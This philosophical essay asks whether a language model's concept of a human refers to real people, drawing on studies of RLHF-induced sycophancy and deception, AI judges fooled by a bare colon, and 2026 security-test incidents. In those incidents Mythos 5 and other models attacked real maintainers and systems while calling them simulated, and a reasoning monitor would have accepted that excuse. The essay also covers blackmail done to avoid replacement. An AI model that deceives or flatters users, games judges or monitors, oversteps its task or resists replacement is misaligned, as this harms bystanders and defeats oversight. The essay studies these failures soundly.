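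On Neander's theory, the kimu's state represents red, because red things trigger it. Millikan accepts that on her theory it represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. A tuned model's state for Bell could be similar, if reports about her trigger it and raters' approval preserves it. Neander's theory would then allow the state to be about Bell, or at least about the reports, however strongly raters had shaped it. On Millikan's theory, its content would depend on why it earned approval, which might be that it matched what raters believe. I find Neander's answer more natural for the kimu, since they would walk up to a red flag even in a crowd of snorf.

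The rater's beliefs are a more serious candidate than her approval for what the concept tracks, because they exist before the model responds and often have the same source as the model's information. A rater who looks up Nora Bell, for example, will probably find the obituary. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the general point that models can reach truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

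### How far approval departs from truth

The disagreement is 10 in 100 in the toy count, but the real figure varies greatly with the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared a model before and after tuning for human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge its computer programs or its answers to questions about long passages. Tuning left the model about as capable at these tasks but taught it to give more convincing wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers about the passages 24 percentage points more often than before, and faulty programs 18 points more often.

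Agreement with the user produces a more regular kind of error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a preference model, which stands in for raters during tuning, on questions in which a user stated a common misconception. The model preferred a response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It did better when the correction came with a helpful explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false response 45 per cent of the time. If a user wrote "I was sorry to hear of Nora Bell's death", a reward of this kind would favour condolences over the correction "she is alive".

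*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the mathematical version of what the toy count suggests. To a first approximation, tuning makes a model more agreeable if the agreeable responses it already produces receive a higher average reward than its other responses. Raters don't have to prefer flattery in general, because even a small average advantage shifts the model towards agreeableness, and further training pushes it in the same direction.

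Training on users' ratings can make matters worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that held flattery in check.

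These results matter more for "you" than for the other test words. A user knows many facts about herself better than anyone else does, so her ratings could in principle tie a model's state for "you" closely to her. But she also likes to be flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering responses as better and trusted them more. A model that learns from such ratings has to track something about the user, namely what she would like to hear, but this may be a poor guide to other facts about her.

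Developers now often replace human raters with other models. In *RLAIF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that this made little difference for summaries. People preferred the tuned model's summaries to an untuned model's 71 per cent of the time when an AI had supplied the judgements, and 73 per cent when humans had. But an AI judge adds another step to the path and makes its own errors. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges often marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Training on such a judge would reward a model for answers with no content about the subject of the question.

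Reynolds predicts that feedback based on people's preferences will improve how well a response fits the conversation before it improves how well the response matches the facts. The studies' findings broadly fit this prediction. But the studies mostly measure what the model writes, so they do not show that its internal states stop tracking facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring both. The team tuned an assistant that advises shoppers, then compared its explicit claims with its "belief", measured by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers in a multiple-choice question. When it was unknown whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the share of misleadingly positive claims rose from about a fifth before tuning to more than four fifths afterwards. The claims also became less closely related to the measured beliefs. A salesman who misleads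 a customer about a car is still thinking about the car. Similarly, tuning for approval may change what a model does with its information about people more than it changes what that information is about.

So Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is strongest for facts that raters can check and don't want to get wrong, such as who proved a theorem. It is weak where raters share the mistake, as with Bell's obituary, and weakest where they would rather not hear the truth.

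### People who never lived

Another argument that the concept of a human isn't about real people comes from fiction. Pre-training rewards a model as much for continuing a story about Sherlock Holmes as for continuing a biography of Peano. If pebbles had nourished frogs as well as flies did, we would hardly say that the frog's cells represented only flies. By the same reasoning, the model's state for "human" would represent anyone a text portrays, real or fictional.

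However, human readers do something similar when they apply their concept of a human to Holmes and expect him to bleed if someone cuts him. They don't need a concept that covers both real and fictional people, because they use their ordinary one, understanding that it applies to Holmes only in pretense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of empty concepts suggests how a theory of content could allow for this. Nobody has ever detected a unicorn, so "unicorn" can't get its content from successful detections, but it might get it from simpler concepts such as "horse" and "horn". Similarly, "fictional detective" might get its content from concepts that people formed by dealing with real detectives.

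This reply works for a model only if the model keeps the pretence separate from fact. Lepori (2026) studies how language models tell whether a sentence describes reality, a hypothetical situation or something inconceivable, and finds directions in their activations that separate possible events from impossible and nonsensical ones. This is relevant, but the reply requires a model to separate real events from fictional ones, and fictional events, such as Holmes lighting his pipe, can be possible too.

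A test could give a model either newspaper reports of Nora Bell's death or a novel in which a character called Nora Bell dies, then ask whether the retired teacher is dead. If the novel makes the model as likely to say yes as the reports do, its state for her mixes living people with characters. If only the reports change the answer, the model is treating them, but not the novel, as evidence about her, which is what one would expect if the state were about the teacher.

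### The machine that only talks

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that a talking machine's words would not refer, although he is usually an ally of those who think that a model's words do. He imagined a machine that could converse well enough to pass for a person but had no sense organs. Two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. He concluded that there was no more reason to think the machine's talk of apples was about apples than to think an ant's trail was a picture of Winston Churchill.

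Putnam considered the reply that the machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen and eaten them. He thought this connection too weak, mainly because the machine would produce the same sentences if apples ceased to exist. A chatbot with no access to new information would likewise write the same sentence about Nora Bell whether she was alive, had died this morning or had died in 2019.

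But information about a person can be out of date and still be about her. And programmers wrote the rules for Putnam's machine, whereas a language model's parameters depend in detail on millions of passages about particular people. If Bell had taught chemistry instead of French, the obituary would have been different, and so would the model's answer about her.

Putnam's brain-in-a-vat thought experiment seems to support a different conclusion, that a model's words refer to something other than people. In it, all thinking creatures have always been brains in a vat, and a computer sends their nerves signals that make them experience an ordinary world. Both the vat and the computer exist by chance. Putnam argued that when these brains think "tree", they are not thinking of real trees, because no real tree has any causal connection to their thoughts. They might be thinking of trees in the image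 the computer produces, or of the program features that produce it. Text could play the same role for a model as the computer's signals do for the brains, in which case "human" would refer to humans in the text.

The comparison fails because people produced the text, and much of it is about other people, whereas no tree helped produce the signals in Putnam's story. A closer comparison would be a brain in a tank whose computer plays it recordings from a real forest. The brain's word "tree" would then much more plausibly refer to the trees in that forest. If one recording had a faulty label, a brain that relied on it would have a false belief about a real tree, just as the chatbot has false information about Bell. The distality problem remains, because the brain's states also carry information about the recordings, but the story no longer gives any special reason to think that "tree" refers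 to the recordings rather than the trees.

### Content without a human name

The candidates so far (a woman, a text and a rater's belief) all have familiar names. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a model's states represent may be alien to us, because its training, the pressures that stabilise its states and the conditions for its success are all unlike ours.

Cappelen and Dever's story of SmartCredit, a network that rates loan applicants, shows how a system whose outputs look familiar could have contents that are unfamiliar to us. Lucie, whom SmartCredit has rated at 550, points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank tells her that it means nothing by itself, but she is understandably sceptical. The number might well track something about applicants that helps the network match human assessors' scores,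 even though no assessor has ever noticed it and no language has a word for it.

Suppose the model's state for death, which lies behind the sentence "Nora Bell died in 2019", becomes active for people with obituaries and for characters killed off in television dramas, but hardly at all for people whose deaths appear only in a parish register. The best description of that state might be "somebody whose story writers treat as finished". Bell fits that description, so the state would be correct about her. The sentence would still be false, because "died" has its ordinary English meaning and Bell has not died.

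The alien-content suggestion therefore casts less doubt on what a model's words mean than on what its internal states represent. It also gives the second frog problem a practical form. A state may refer to Bell herself and still not represent her as a living human being. Similarly, a state that matches the general concept "human" in nearly all ordinary text may cover a slightly different class, such as people whom writers describe in detail. The difference should show in cases that text neglects, and researchers could look for it there.

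### The dispute over personal data

European data-protection authorities have disagreed over a similar-sounding question, whether a model's parameters contain information about people or only fragments of language. In July 2024 the Hamburg data-protection commissioner took the view that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds tokens and the relations among them, not records about individuals. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected this as a general rule. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting such data from it or obtaining them through queries is insignificant, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025, in a case about a bank's creditors, that the same data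 can be personal for someone able to identify the individual and not for someone who can't. That November the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the law. The legal test is thus whether someone can identify a person, not what any state in the model represents. Nora Bell may have a claim if typing her name reliably produces the false report of her death, even if every state involved represents only text. Information that is about her could fall outside the law if nobody could connect it with her.

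## Whether reference would make a model's concern reach real people

A chatbot tuned to be harmless will usually refuse to help someone poison a well. Suppose the refusal comes from something like concern for whoever drinks the water. If the model's concept of a human refers only to patterns of words, that concern may not be about anybody, and it may seem that the people at the well can't rely on it. Whether people can rely on such concern matters most for systems more capable than today's, which might be able to act against people without anyone stopping them.

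### Care inherited from human text

Human writing is full of concern for other people. To predict such writing, a model has to predict what concerned people say and do, and preference tuning then rewards it for answering as a considerate person would. One might therefore hope that a system trained on human text would keep some concern for humans, even if it became very powerful and its developers had only partly succeeded in shaping its goals.

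A model's concern for people might not need to be strong to keep them alive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a highly capable AI with the wrong goals to kill everyone, partly because people use resources that it could use for something else. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied on the forum LessWrong that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of such a system's resources, so even very slight concern could be enough.

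Soares doubted that a model with slight concern for people would care about the right thing. Many possible values are close to respecting what people want but differ from it, and a system with one of those could treat people terribly. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces preferences related to what developers reward, but rarely the ones developers intend. They compare this with the human taste for sweetness. That taste evolved because sugar supplies energy, but people now satisfy it with sweeteners that supply almost none. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that learned to please its users might come to prefer something that gives pleased replies more reliably than people do.

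This objection doesn't depend on any theory of reference. People who drink diet lemonade know what sugar is, and their word "sugar" refers to sugar, but they choose a substitute anyway. A model could likewise have a concept that refers to living people but prefer something else.

### Concern about nobody

The argument that a model without reference can't care for people runs roughly as follows.

1. Concern for people has to be about people.
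2. A model's concern is about people only if its concept of a human refers to them.
3. The concept does not refer to them.
4. So the model's concern can't protect them.

The first three steps support a narrower conclusion, that the model has no concern about people. The fourth also needs the premise that concern about nobody can't affect what happens to anybody, which is false. For example, when the woman tells a chatbot that someone is breaking down her door, its question "Are you safe?" addresses no one on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account. But if it then tells her to leave by the back door and call the police, and she does, she is safer. The argument works if "care" means an attitude towards someone, but not if it means treatment that does them good.

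A stronger version of the worry is that concern learned from text might respond to whatever writers describe as harmful, and so fail where nobody has described the harm. Suppose a factory asks a model to choose a solvent, and the only sign of danger is a table of liver measurements from exposed workers that no one has interpreted. A model that responds to injury would object to the solvent, while one that responds to descriptions of injury might not, and workers could die as a result. But this is a difference in what the models respond to, and an experimenter could test for it by supplying such tables, without first deciding what a model's concepts refer to.

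### Reference without concern

The converse, that a model whose concept refers to people will care for them, is more plainly false. A fraudster who empties a widow's bank account has to keep track of who she is, what she owns and whom she trusts. His thoughts are about her, which is how he robs her and not somebody else. If a system is going to harm people, referring to them accurately makes it more dangerous.

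Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model that refers to people must also care about them, and neither of their two conditions for reference requires wanting anyone to do well. Someone who thinks reference brings concern could point to tuning for harmlessness, which might give some of a model's states the function of protecting people. But a state can have a function without performing it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

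### Same parameters, same conduct

Theories that base reference on history make it an especially poor guide to conduct. A language model computes the probability

P(next token | x, θ),

where x is the text so far and θ is the model's parameters. Its training history doesn't appear in the formula, and can affect the result only through the parameters that training produced. So two models with the same parameters give every possible reply the same probability. Connected to the same tools and given the same random choices, they will also do the same things.

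Suppose one model is an ordinary chatbot and the other is the swamp model, whose states aren't about anyone according to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory. Both would refuse to help poison the well, in the same words and equally often. The two Twin Earth models would also behave identically, even though they refer to different populations. A person who needed advice would have no reason to prefer one model to the other.

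A model's history can still be evidence about its conduct. Developers don't get good parameters by luck, so a record of careful tuning is a reason to expect harmless replies. But this evidence is indirect, and less informative than looking at the replies.

Many philosophers and scientists would object that this underrates content, because they attribute content to internal states in order to explain and predict behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a good theory of content for neural networks should help researchers predict what will happen when they intervene on a state. If a state represents a woman as alive, for instance, switching it should change the tense of the verbs and also stop the model from suggesting that somebody phone her. Nobody could predict that from a list of activations. The Othello researchers relied on this sort of prediction when they flipped a disc in the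 model's internal representation of the board.

This is a good reason to say that models have states with content. But the same switch would have the same effect in the swamp model, so the prediction depends on what the state does now, and history explains how it came to do that. One can reply that accidental copies never occur, and that biologists explain hearts by their history without worrying about hearts formed by accident. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict what a model will do and can't tell from its history what a given state does.

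Three things therefore matter for the people affected: which beings a model classifies as human in unfamiliar cases, whether it classifies a given person as real, and whether that changes what it does. A model whose concepts are partly unlike ours might exclude some people we count as human. In 2026, a series of security tests produced an unfamiliar case, in which a model encountered a programmer only through an online account.

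### The programmer whom a model took for a character

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

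The model called the people it was targeting "personas" in its reasoning. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as unsure to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

Under a causal theory, the model's connection to the maintainer was unusually good, because it was reading the maintainer's own pages and sending messages to the maintainer's own account rather than relying on old text about them. When it wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character, the statement was false, but it was still about a real person, much as a reader of a genuine diary might mistake the diarist for a fictional character. A system can therefore refer to someone even when it writes that they don't exist, and in this case the reference did not protect the maintainer.

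In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mistake caused the attack by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access. On long tasks, a system periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or stopped it and asked about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

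With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. "Continuing" here includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

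The clarifications changed the model's answers, so it is hard to explain the attack by saying the model couldn't distinguish a real person from a character. It could draw the distinction when asked, but the distinction made little difference to what it did. An explicit instruction cut the attacks from 25 to 3. Mythos 5 seems to have responded more to being told what not to do than to being told who would get hurt, though the instruction came on top of the clarifications and the team did not report its effect alone.

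It is unclear whether this shows that the model believed the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. People do things they admit are harmful, and we don't infer that they disbelieve what they admit. But a person's answers and actions normally draw on the same belief, which is less certain for a model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, in which case there may be no single belief behind both. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison answered yes when asked whether the attack would harm a real person, in circumstances where they frequently attacked. Three of them (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic) showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

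When a model attacked, its written reasoning often didn't mention harm to real people or systems. Such harm came up in 11 to 57 per cent of these runs, depending on the model. Even if a model's concept of a human refers to real people, it can fail to protect them if the model doesn't apply it when choosing what to do.

### Bad reasons for thinking that someone is fake

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, they judged 15 kinds of justification in the answers clearly invalid. Mythos 5 gave more of these than any other model tested. The most common relied on a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or bait planted by the exercise's designers, but many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also reasoned that a legitimate exercise would never require an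 attack on an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

These answers bear on what the model counts as human. It treated working the way many programmers now do as a sign of being a machine. The evidence suggests that its concept of a human was narrower when this helped it continue the task, which would not be expected if the concept were simply too narrow. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the task continue. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it had been working on the attack. The team describes this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks, but says its evidence about the cause is indirect because it lacks information about how Anthropic trained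 the model.

A larger test put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. In each exercise, the model had a legitimate target but could also reach outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
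| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver anything, but judging by their stated reasoning, only Opus 5.5 held back mainly because the attack was out of scope or would do harm. GPT-5.5 might go further if the attack were easier. So good conduct in a test is weak evidence of concern, as is reference. Even Opus 5.5's stated reasoning is ambiguous, because a model can refuse to go beyond its task without thinking about the person outside it.

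The rates for Anthropic's newer models may also be low because these models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs in the simulator it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

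### Knowing that a target is real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the three incidents the company examined in depth, the models differed in whether they took their targets to be real.

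Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model had already recognised that the company was real, so it was the information about permission that changed its conduct.

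An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that this was a replica of the whole internet. When it eventually realised its error, it stopped its attack. This is the clearest case in these reports of a model treating people differently once it took them to be real. But stopping may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

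Another incident in this group, separate from the British one, also involved Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Clearer indications that they were real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It sometimes responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

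In the British replays, by contrast, 16 clarifications made no difference. The two findings can both be right, because the incidents and edits were different. Together they suggest that taking people to be real can affect this model's conduct, but that the evidence that they are real has to be very strong and may not be enough in every setting.

Anthropic first said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this claim, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. For example, it had found that when fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the individual results from the incident without the preceding context, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside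 observer would see its answer. Analyses of its internal activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state or conflicted with it.

If that is right, "this is simulated" may sometimes have worked as an excuse. An excuse only makes sense for a system that treats real people as a reason to stop, so the finding could be a mildly encouraging sign of what Mythos 5 had learned, though it would be discouraging that the model got round it so easily. Or training may have rewarded reasoning that ends in permission to continue, and the model may have produced such reasoning without the distinction between real and simulated people itself affecting what it did. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have accepted the excuse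 and missed the incident.

### Runs that a model called real and runs that it called a test

An earlier result appears to point the opposite way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed each model in an invented company whose staff planned to replace it. The model had access to the company's email and could avoid replacement by threatening to reveal an executive's secret. In one version, the team asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

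If concern for real people had governed the model's behavior, we would expect the reverse, since there is more reason to spare a real executive than an invented one. But the team sorted these runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning them at random, so whatever led it to write "test" in a given run may also have led it to behave well. A model that suspects a test also has a reason for restraint unrelated to the executive, since somebody may be judging it.

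In the 2026 incidents, calling the target simulated often went with harmful conduct, while in the 2025 study calling the scenario a test went with restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues make a distinction that helps reconcile these findings. A model may think the people and systems around it are simulated, which removes a reason to hold back, or that someone is assessing its alignment, which gives it a reason to hold back. Both thoughts can occur in the same run, so counting how often "this isn't real" appears in a model's output doesn't distinguish between them.

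An experiment could separate concern for people from concern about being reviewed by telling a model that a person is real or invented and, independently, that someone will or won't review what it does. A model concerned for people should harm real people less often than invented ones even when it expects no review. If it did so only when it expected a review, its good conduct would depend on the reviewer, even if its word "human" referred to the person it might hurt.
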